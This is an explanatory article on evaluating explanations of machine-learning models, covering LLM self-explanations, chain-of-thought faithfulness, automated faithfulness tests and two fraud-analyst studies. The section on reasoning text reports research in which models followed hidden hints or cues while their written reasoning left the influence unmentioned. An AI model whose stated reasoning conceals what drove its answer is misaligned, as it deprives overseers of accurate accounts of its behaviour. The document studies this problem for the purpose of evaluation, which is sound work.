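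The other method, CELL, needs only text. It searches for a small edit to the prompt that changes the answer in a chosen way, much as a counterfactual explanation does for a classifier. In one example, a model answered "Airline" when asked for the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles. CELL changed "way" to "price", and the model answered "$1,099". The search took only ten calls to the model, but the edit turned the prompt into a different question, so the new answer does little to explain why the model had recommended flying. A developer should check that an edit keeps the question's meaning before treating it as an explanation.

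MExGen and CELL can connect to models downloaded from Hugging Face or served through vLLM, a program for running models, using OpenAI's API format. Teams with another supplier may have to write their own connection. On its *ICX360* page, IBM also advises users to have sufficient computing resources, such as graphics processors. Even when the main model runs elsewhere, teams may need to run a smaller model on their own machines to compute the text-only scores. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports using MExGen through the toolkit on three open models, but with probabilities rather than the text-only mode that many customers of hosted models would need.

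A customer can run these methods without the supplier's help. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that this makes it harder for the supplier to hide unwanted behaviour, because the customer chooses which altered prompts to send.

### Asking the model to explain itself

Asking the chatbot why it said yes is much easier and takes one extra call. It might reply that the returns policy allows 30 days. The developers can test this by changing the policy to 14 days. If the chatbot now says that customers can return opened headphones within 14 days, the policy did determine the deadline. But if it still allows the return when the prompt contains no policy, its explanation left out whatever led it to accept opened headphones.

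Changing a factor that the model names in its explanation can therefore confirm that the factor matters, but it can't show that the explanation is complete. Because answers vary between runs, the developers should also repeat the test. If the chatbot allows the return in nine of ten runs with the reviews and in two of ten without them, the reviews probably influenced it. Those 20 calls cost more than the eight needed to test every combination once.

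*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses a more direct version of the test, in which the model proposes an edit that should change its answer. The study checks whether the edit changes the answer, how close the edited text is to the original, and whether the edit targets words that people had marked as important. If an edit targets those words but does not change the answer, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

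#### Do explanations help predict the next answer?

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its answer to a similar question. They took real records from seven datasets, such as descriptions of heart patients, and paired each with another record that differed in at most two features. A model answered a yes-or-no question about the first record and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for the second record, both with and without the explanation. The test covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs.

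The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models had gains of 11% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

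However, for 5% to 15% of the pairs, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which killed the men.

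In the income dataset, Mayne and colleagues found misleading explanations more often when the second record had a different education level or occupation, while changes in sex, race or age made no difference. This suggests that the misleading explanations don't mostly hide reliance on sensitive attributes. The researchers think the models mainly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant features. The result applies only to the models and datasets tested, so it doesn't replace a check for discrimination.

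*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both people and models, although the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions. The explanations also made people more confident, which is useful when an explanation is right but could make a misleading one more harmful.

#### Comparison with removing passages

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked models to list the most important parts of an article they had just summarised, then applied the same deletion test. With text-only scores, DeepSeek-V3's list scored 10.5 on one-sentence summaries, against 12.7 for C-LIME, and 13.5 against 14.1 on longer summaries. The smaller Granite-3.3 trailed C-LIME by more, scoring 12.4 against 15.4 and 8.9 against 11.9.

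C-LIME had an advantage because the test used the same score it had used to choose its passages. A single call to a strong model may therefore be a good way to choose which passages to test first. The developers could ask for the five most likely passages out of 40 and remove only those, one at a time, which would take six calls instead of 40.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a single run is not definitive evidence that an explanation is faithful, because both answers and explanations vary between runs. It also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate. A product team that wants to show explanations to customers should therefore compare its chatbot's accuracy with and without the request.

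### Reading the reasoning text

Many language models write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps look like a record of how the model reached its answer, and developers can read them without calling the model again. In the shop's case, they might mention that two customers had returned opened pairs, which would lead the developers directly to the reviews.

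Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a model's explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced the answer. In one experiment, they rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "A". In another, the prompt suggested an answer. The models often followed these cues but gave other reasons for their answers. Across 13 types of reasoning task, the cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

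The models in that study were older ones that wrote out their reasoning when prompted. Chen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length before answering. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggested answer or a solution hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

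How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A team that tested only harmful hints could wrongly conclude that the model discloses nearly everything. *Lie to Me* also cites a study in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, though that study used only hints that gave a user's opinion.

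#### Evidence from newer models

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because the tests work only when a model is misled by the hint. Their prediction test doesn't have this limitation, and it gave similar results when they used reasoning text instead of the explanations written for users. Settings that made models reason harder brought only limited improvement. So for these fairly simple yes-or-no questions, reasoning text helps predict a model's behaviour but doesn't fully explain it.

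Another 2026 result suggests that models hold information that a reader can't recover from the text they write. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained probes to predict from a model's internal activations whether it would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did as well as a language model that read all of it, and probes applied afterwards did better. A team using a hosted model can't use such probes because it has no access to the activations.

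Anthropic wrote in its 2025 model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Mayne and colleagues quote, that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A product team therefore has little basis for telling customers or auditors that a model's reasoning text shows why it gave an answer.

The shop can test its own prompts to measure how often the reasoning text mentions a review that changed the answer. The developers could add a false but harmless claim to a retrieved review in 200 test conversations and compare the answers with those from unaltered prompts. If the claim changes 50 answers and the reasoning text mentions the review in 20 of them, the text disclosed the influence 40% of the time. The developers would then know not to rule out a review as the cause just because the text doesn't mention it. When the text does mention a review, they can remove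 that review and see whether the answer changes.

One advantage of reasoning text is that the model writes it while producing the original answer, whereas the other approaches require new calls, possibly to an updated model. The shop should therefore save the full prompt, the answer, the model version and any reasoning text it receives, and investigate serious complaints quickly, while it can still query the same model.

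## Automated tests of whether an explanation is right

The shop's developers test an explanation against the model when they remove a review to see whether the chatbot's answer changes. Researchers automate similar tests and run them on thousands of inputs to compare explainers. Because these functionally-grounded evaluations are automated, a team can repeat them whenever it changes a model. Five kinds are common.

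| Test | Procedure | Access needed | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion or insertion | Remove the top-ranked features, or add them to an empty input, and record the score | Scores | The model's score responds strongly to these features |
| Retraining | Remove the top-ranked features from the whole dataset and train a new model | Training data and the means to train | The features held information that the new model couldn't get elsewhere |
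| Randomisation | Scramble the model's weights, or train it on shuffled labels, and explain the same inputs again | Weights, or training data for the labels | The explanation depends on what the model learned |
| Planted rule | Explain a model whose rule the team already knows | A model the team builds itself | The explainer can find this kind of rule |
| Stability | Change an input slightly and compare the explanations | Whatever the explainer needs | Similar cases get similar explanations |

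### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test like the one used on MExGen, the score falls faster when the explainer's ranking is better. In an insertion test, a program adds the features to an empty input in the same order, and the score should rise quickly. Two related measures use a fixed number of top features. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when the program removes those features, and sufficiency is the drop when it keeps only them. Suppose a payment scores 0.8 with all its features, 0.2 without the top three, and 0.7 with only those three. Comprehensiveness is then 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.1, a good result because sufficiency should be close to zero.

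*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) lists many ways of computing faithfulness and notes that they all broadly measure how predictions change when the input changes. As with LIME and SHAP, the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, which weakens these tests. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) gives this as a reason to doubt deletion and insertion scores. A model may give a photo full of grey holes a low prediction score because the photo looks strange, whatever the holes covered.

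Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their image classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary test photos. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new model trained on photos with the same share of pixels replaced reached 63.53%. Missing information therefore accounts for only about 13 points of the 76-point fall, and the rest came from showing the first model a kind of image it had never seen.

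### Retraining

Hooker and colleagues addressed this by retraining the model after each removal, a procedure they named ROAR (remove and retrain). They ranked the pixels in every training and test image, replaced the top fraction, trained a new model from scratch and measured its accuracy. A better explainer should make accuracy fall further. They also removed pixels at random for comparison.

They tested 18 explainers on three image datasets, training five models on each altered dataset. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals) did worse than removing pixels at random. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine explanations of 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better than random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* found a similar weakness on smaller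 images. When integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP chose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone.

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained model, which is different from the one the explainer described. The very poor results for integrated gradients, which Google offers in its cloud toolkit, therefore may not mean that its explanations were wrong. For example, the credit model uses only postcode, although income carries the same information. Without postcode, a retrained model would use income and be just as accurate, so ROAR would count against an explainer that had correctly named postcode. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can delay the fall in accuracy, and test several levels of removal for that reason.

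The ROAR paper compares the two tests on an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. The other 12 were deliberately ranked first, the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative features began to be removed. However, by the paper's formula all 16 features share a source of noise, and a linear model can use the 12 "uninformative" features to cancel it. The original model may therefore have relied on them, as the test without retraining indicated. ROAR tests which features are informative in the data, while a developer looking for a fault needs to know which ones the current model uses.

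#### Better scores from blurring

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, also found that ROAR rewards explanations for highlighting solid areas. They removed half of each bird photo without using the model, either as random single pixels or as one random rectangle. Accuracy after retraining was 71% with the pixels removed but 28% with the rectangle removed, because a rectangle can take out a whole wing or head.

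Song and colleagues then blurred the explanations of existing methods. Blurring uses only the explanation, so it can't add information about the model. Yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such distortions. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared may have scored well partly because of this effect, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects. Song and colleagues would still use ROAR, but recommend reporting how smooth each explanation is beside its score. They tested only images, so the bias may differ for text and tables.

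### Randomised models

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether an explanation depends on the model at all. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and explained the same images again after each step. An explanation that describes what the model learned should change as more of the weights become random.

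When the researchers damaged the model, the pictures from plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using a late layer of the network. The pictures from guided backpropagation and from its combination with Grad-CAM did not change, however severe the damage. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses neither a model nor training data. A developer who saw the outline of a bird in such a picture could conclude that the model had recognised the bird.

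With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several layers had lost their learned weights, but the signs of the attributions no longer matched the originals. Rank correlation with the original explanation fell to about zero when the researchers included the signs, and stayed high when they ignored them. A team that displays only the size of each attribution would therefore miss the change.

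In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained each model until it had memorised more than 95% of them. These models performed no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which could wrongly suggest that the model had learned to recognise it.

Passing either check shows only that the explanation changes with the model, and it might change from one wrong answer to another. Failing is more informative, though *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes this. It shows that the result depends on the data, and proposes testing with images that contain two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One model learns to name the shape and another the digit, so the explainer should highlight a different object for each. Guided backpropagation passed this test. Perhaps it can pick out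 the right object when there are two, but can't reveal a broken model when there is only one.

A team that uses a model through a supplier's API can't scramble the model's weights. If the explainer uses only the model's outputs, as LIME and Kernel SHAP do, the team can instead replace the API with a small program that returns unrelated scores. If the explanation stays the same, the explainer or its settings are producing it.

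### Planted rules

The two-object images also contain a planted rule, because their makers know which object decides the label. A product team can plant a rule with less work by writing the model by hand. It might replace the fraud filter with one line of code that blocks payments above 500 euros from new devices, then check that the explainer identifies those two features and scores the others near zero. A handwritten rule also avoids the risk that a trained model has learned something other than what its makers intended.

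An explainer that handles this rule may still fail on a real model with 30 interacting features. The test works best for questions with one agreed answer, such as whether the model ignores a feature. It is harder to judge how much credit each feature deserves, even when everyone can read the rule.

### Stability

For a stability test, a program makes a small change to an input, such as adding one euro to a payment, and measures how much the attributions change. *XAI_EVALS* (Seth, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) uses the average change, (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − aᵢ′|. If two attributions go from 0.40 and 0.30 to 0.38 and 0.33, the result is 0.025. The team should first measure how much the explainer's results vary between runs, as in Patel's check.

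Some instability is correct. If the filter treats payments above 500 euros differently, the explanations for 499 and 501 euros should differ. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, handle most such cases by expecting similar explanations only when similar inputs also get the same output. A perfectly stable explainer can still be useless, for example if it returns the same chart for every payment.

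### How reasonable tests pick different winners

The tests disagree about which explainer better describes the fraud score from the LIME and SHAP example, even though anyone can read the score's rule. The table compares the actual change in the score with the change implied by each explainer's attributions. The LIME attributions use its narrowest neighbourhood.

| Test | Actual change | LIME | SHAP |
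|---|---|---|---|
| Delete new device | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Delete high amount | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Delete both | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Add new device to an empty payment | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Add high amount to an empty payment | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

LIME scores better when the program deletes one feature at a time, and SHAP scores better when it deletes both at once. Neither matches the insertion results, but SHAP is closer. The two tie on a test that uses only the order of the features, because both rank the new device first. The choice of test can therefore decide which explainer scores better, so a team should choose the test before it sees any scores.

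Tests also disagree on real models. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) evaluated written explanations of answers to questions about images. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency had correlations below 0.2 with another measure of faithfulness on both datasets. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (2022) cites evidence that automated scores depend heavily on the model, which makes it hard to compare explanations from different classifiers.

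### Software that runs the tests

Quantus, xai_evals and EvalxNLP are free packages that calculate such scores.

| | Quantus | xai_evals | EvalxNLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Several types, but no measures specific to text | Tables and images | Text classification |
| Measures | Faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation, axioms | Faithfulness, sensitivity, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and others | Faithfulness, plausibility, complexity |
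| Evidence offered for the package | Separate research on which measures are reliable | Worked examples | One case study and a survey of 20 users |

Quantus has the widest range of measures. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists its six groups, one of which, robustness, corresponds to stability. Localisation measures check whether the attribution falls on the relevant part of an image, and axiomatic measures check mathematical properties, such as whether attributions add up to the score. Researchers are still adding to the package, for example with a 2025 quality measure from *Evaluate with the Inverse*. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) introduces MetaQuantus, a tool for finding out which measures are reliable.

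Seth and colleagues wrote xai_evals at the Indian company Arya.ai, and it includes their own explainer, DlBacktrace. Their report demonstrates the package but doesn't check its scores against known answers, and some of the published formulas are wrong or incomplete:

- The formula for faithfulness on tables multiplies each attribution's size by the change in the score. Multiplying every attribution by ten would make an explainer look ten times more faithful. The formula also can't give a negative result, but the example output for SHAP is −0.568, so the software must calculate something else.
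- The formula for monotonicity compares the signs of neighbouring attributions and leaves out the model's output. Rearranging the columns of a table could change the result.
- The measure that the report credits to Adebayo and colleagues changes pixels, whereas their test randomises weights.

The package calculates its image measures with Quantus, so those may be implemented correctly. A team should read the code for the tabular measures before relying on them.

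*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) covers eight explainers, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. Deleting whole words can give inaccurate faithfulness scores, so it perturbs the words more gently. To measure plausibility, it compares each explanation with the words people had marked as reasons for the label. In a case study on film reviews, DeepLIFT had the best faithfulness scores overall, integrated gradients gave the simplest explanations, and SHAP's explanations best matched the words people had marked. A team that chose by plausibility would have picked SHAP, although DeepLIFT appeared to describe the model better.

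The 20 users rated EvalxNLP's usability above 3 out of 5 on every question, but those ratings are not evidence that its scores are right. EvalxNLP has no stability measures yet. It includes guided backpropagation but no randomisation test, which might expose that method's weakness.

### Whether the scores predict usefulness

The main objection to all these tests is that an explainer can do well on them without helping anybody. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 online participants. People studied images with the model's answer and an explanation for each, then predicted the model's answers for new images without explanations. The researchers divided these people's accuracy by that of people who had never seen explanations, so a result above 1 means the explanations helped.

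The three tasks were discovering that a model told wolves from huskies by the background, learning how a model classified leaves, and understanding a model's mistakes on ordinary photos. Of the six explainers, Grad-CAM had the best result on the wolves, 1.34, and the worst on the photos, 0.90. All six helped a little on the leaves, with results from 1.05 to 1.13, but none helped on the photos. Colin and colleagues report that no faithfulness measure appeared to predict when an explainer would be useful. Measures of how complicated an explanation looked seemed to predict failures better.

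The study had only 18 combinations of six explainers and three tasks, with about 30 people in each, so it could have missed a modest correlation. The participants were crowd workers who spent five to eight minutes on a task, and an engineer who knows the product might learn more from the same picture. Still, Grad-CAM fell from first to last place, which makes any general ranking of explainers doubtful.

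The evidence on counterfactual explanations is similar. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared automated scores with people's ratings of explanation quality. The correlations were generally small and varied by dataset. Combining several scores didn't reliably predict the ratings better, and adding more scores often made the predictions worse. However, the ratings measure how plausible people found the explanations rather than how useful the explanations were.

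The objection is a convincing reason not to choose an explainer by its score, but a weaker reason not to use the tests to reject one. If an explainer gives the same picture for a trained model and a random one, it can't help a developer debug the trained one, however much people like it. Rejection requires a clear failure, though, because there may be no agreed pass mark. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, reviewed 15 surveys and found no agreed threshold for an acceptable score on any criterion.

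### Matching the test to the task

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that explanations serve different goals, so no single measure suits them all. Löfström and colleagues would instead compare explainers by appropriate trust, which must be measured with people because it is defined by how well users tell a model's correct predictions from its errors and act accordingly.

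In spring 2025, 20 researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to design evaluations that others could reuse. One speaker had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable systems in 160 publications. Stumpf and colleagues report that the group recommended checking fidelity (their word for faithfulness) and stability first, and running user studies only on explanations that are technically sound. The remaining criteria should depend on the explanation's purpose. An auditor needs to understand the system and needs explanations that cover enough cases. For people improving a model, the main outcome is how much the model improves.

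The group also warned that an improvement after people have seen explanations doesn't show that the explanations caused it. It has planned three studies, which have no results yet. In one, medical experts who are shown explanations will correct a model that classifies tumours on 20 images, about three of which it gets wrong. Other experts will do the same without explanations, and the researchers will retrain the model on each set of corrections and compare the results. The other two studies cover hiring and intensive-care triage.

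A product team can use this kind of comparison to validate an automated score for its own task. Suppose a fraud team tries five explainers with its analysts and ranks them by how many correct decisions the analysts make with each. If a deletion test ranks the five in the same order, that is fairly strong evidence that the test suits the task, because a random order would match only once in 120 times. With three explainers, it would match once in six. The trial also has to be large enough that the analysts' ranking isn't just noise. The team could then use the deletion test to screen new versions of those explainers, and repeat the trial when the model or the analysts' task changes.

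## Two experiments with fraud analysts

Two research teams tested whether explanations help professional fraud analysts decide which suspicious payments to approve. Both experiments are application-grounded evaluations involving the same large online retailer and the same three analysts.

The retailer's model, a random forest, scores each payment from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves payments that score below 500, which make up 82.1% of the total, and rejects those above 617, another 3.2%. Analysts review the payments in between, along with some that the retailer's own rules flag, so they work mostly on cases where the model's score is inconclusive.

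### The 2021 experiment

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave the analysts 1,300 past payments in three stages. In the first stage, the analysts saw only the data about each payment, such as the shipping address and the time since the last transaction. In the second, they also saw the model's score. In the third, they also saw an explanation from LIME, Tree SHAP or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a payment's path through each tree and credits each feature with the changes in the score along the way. Every explanation listed the six features with the largest attributions, in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it.

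The researchers picked the payments so that half were fraudulent.

| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
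| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The score made the analysts about 15 seconds faster (p < .01) but less accurate (p = .08), leaving their accuracy little better than chance. The researchers counted p-values below .10 as significant, so the drop in accuracy would not be significant at the more common threshold of .05. Explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but no explainer differed significantly from the score alone in accuracy or time, and none matched the accuracy analysts achieved with the data alone.

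SHAP's lead of 8.7 percentage points over the score alone has a 90% interval of about 1 to 16 points, by a rough calculation from the published figures. In a single comparison, that lead would be barely significant, but Jesus and colleagues adjusted their tests for the number of comparisons. They chose their sample size to detect differences of about 15 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller gain.

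### What the second team changed

The follow-up came from Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*. Four of the first study's seven authors took part. The team thought that the earlier experiment differed from the analysts' real work in two main ways: it had far too many frauds, and it treated all mistakes as equally costly. They made these changes:

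- They kept the actual fraud rate among reviewed payments, which was 15%.
- They measured the money lost through wrong decisions.
- They let analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work.
- They added two placebo conditions. One showed randomly chosen features and the other showed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.
- They used 500 payments in each of the seven conditions.
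- They asked the same questions about confidence and information quality in every condition, and interviewed the analysts afterwards.

Accuracy depends heavily on the fraud rate. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition of the second experiment.

### Weighing mistakes by money

The second team's measure, Percent Dollar Regret (PDR), is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

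PDR = [ Σ α × v + Σ (β + δ × λ) × v ] / Σ (1 + λ) × v

Here v is a payment's value. The first sum covers approved frauds, the second covers blocked legitimate payments, and the one below the line covers all legitimate payments. The team set the other values from past data and conversations with the analysts:

- α = 3. An approved fraud costs three times the payment's value, including the lost goods, card fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.
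- β = 0.5. Half of wrongly blocked customers abandon the purchase, and the rest pay another way.
- λ = 3. A customer's future purchases are worth three times the current one.
- δ = 0.1. One in ten wrongly blocked customers never comes back.

The paper prints α as −3, but the formula needs a positive number, or missed frauds would lower the regret.

With these values, blocking a legitimate payment costs 0.8 times its value and approving a fraud costs 3 times its value. In this invented example, two analysts review the same five payments:

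| Payment | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| $200, legitimate | Approves, no loss | Approves, no loss |
| $100, legitimate | Approves, no loss | Approves, no loss |
| $100, legitimate | Blocks, loses $80 | Blocks, loses $80 |
| $50, fraud | Approves, loses $150 | Blocks, no loss |
| $300, fraud | Blocks, no loss | Approves, loses $900 |

The possible revenue is 4 × $400 = $1,600. Analyst A's PDR is 230/1,600, or 14.4%, and analyst B's is 980/1,600, or 61.3%. Both made three correct decisions out of five, so their accuracy is the same.

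Some of the values are guesses. For example, the team had no data on how many blocked customers abandon a purchase, and assumed that half do. They therefore recalculated PDR for a range of values and found no significant difference between conditions for any combination.

PDR counts an escalated payment as a correct decision, on the assumption that the senior analyst gets it right, but the team added ten minutes to the decision time for each escalation.

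### Slower decisions and no measurable gain

| What the analysts saw | PDR | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Rated the information as high quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 43% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 54% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 64% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 60% |
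| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 68% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | Below 43% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | Below 43% |

The score alone made the analysts 28 seconds faster on average (p = .0001) and more accurate (p = .03). About 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations, so the size of the saving depends heavily on the assumed ten minutes. PDR hardly changed because the analysts blocked fewer legitimate payments but still missed about half the frauds, and missing a fraud is the more expensive mistake.

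No explainer significantly improved PDR, accuracy or the escalation rate over the score alone. The analysts were slower with SHAP (p = .01), with TreeInterpreter (p = .03) and with the three explainers combined (p = .03). LIME's smaller delay was not significant. SHAP added 16 seconds per payment, of which about 10 were the analysts' own reviewing time and the rest came from escalations. For a team that reviews 1,000 payments a day, that adds up to more than four hours.

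The placebo conditions gave similar results to the real explainers. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts, so an explanation only gives them more to read. Part of the delay may also come from unfamiliarity, since SHAP was the first explainer the analysts saw. The team suspects that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time they reached the placebos.

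### Why the studies seem to disagree

The two studies' results conflict on the effect of the score, which seemed to make the analysts less accurate in 2021 and more accurate in 2022. Amarasinghe and colleagues overstate the disagreement about explainers by writing that the first study found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from them. Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. Their abstract says that all the explainers improved accuracy over the score, but doesn't mention this.

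The different fraud rates explain part of the gap. The middle column below shows the 2021 accuracy recalculated for a 15% fraud rate, assuming the analysts would have caught the same share of frauds and blocked the same share of legitimate payments.

| What the analysts saw | 2021, as published | 2021, recalculated for 15% fraud | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
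| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |

After this adjustment, four of the five conditions agree to within three points, while the score-only condition differs by about ten. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect little fraud may do worse when half the payments are fraudulent. But that should have affected every condition, so it doesn't readily explain why one stands out. The 2021 score-only figure comes from just 200 payments, and an unusual batch could have made it too low. That would have made the score appear to reduce accuracy and the explanations appear to restore it.

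### What the samples could detect

The 2022 experiment is good evidence against a large benefit from these explainers in this job. By a rough calculation, the combined accuracy of the three explainers was within about three points of the accuracy of the score alone. A gain of one or two points could have gone unnoticed.

The evidence on missed fraud is much weaker. At a 15% fraud rate, each condition had only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and 38% to 41% with an explainer, a drop that would matter to a retailer if real. But with so few frauds, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points or more. The paper reports nearly 70% power to detect the observed slowdown, meaning that if the true slowdown were that size, about 70% of repeat experiments would detect it. It doesn't report power for PDR, where a null result matters most.

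Each experiment also had only three analysts. The researchers assigned payments to conditions at random, but every analyst went through the stages in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparisons. Testing more payments would make the results more precise for the three analysts in each experiment, but would not show whether less experienced analysts benefit more.

### Confidence without better decisions

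Explanations made the analysts feel better informed. They rated the available information as high quality for 60% to 68% of payments with an explainer, against 54% with the score alone. They were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME, against 24% with the score alone. But they escalated about as many payments as before, and LIME had the worst PDR of any condition, although the difference was not significant.

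These preferences may not be stable either. In the 2021 experiment, the same three analysts rated LIME worst for helping them decide quickly. Jesus and colleagues thought this was because its explanations were repetitive. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in almost 90% of its explanations. The questions differed between the studies, since the second team asked about all the information on the screen.

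The analysts could tell good explanations from bad ones and rated the random and irrelevant features much lower, but these features did not make their decisions measurably worse. One analyst said they stopped using explanations that made no sense, which made reviewing faster, while another checked each explanation against the data. The analysts wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been in the past. One suggested putting the most important information in a single window to avoid scrolling, a change a product team could try without any explainer.

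In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians who diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces responded similarly. They found the AI and its explanations useful, but the support had little effect on their diagnoses.

### Results from other tasks

The largest recent synthesis of such experiments, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), also found little benefit. Across 33 studies of classification tasks, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations compared with AI predictions alone (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16), which would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Without the studies at high risk of bias, the estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. The effects of feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ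 significantly.

Haag also found that AI with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no support. A vendor could quote that figure as the benefit of explanations, although most of the improvement seems to come from the AI's predictions. The analysis leaves out experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, so it includes neither fraud study.

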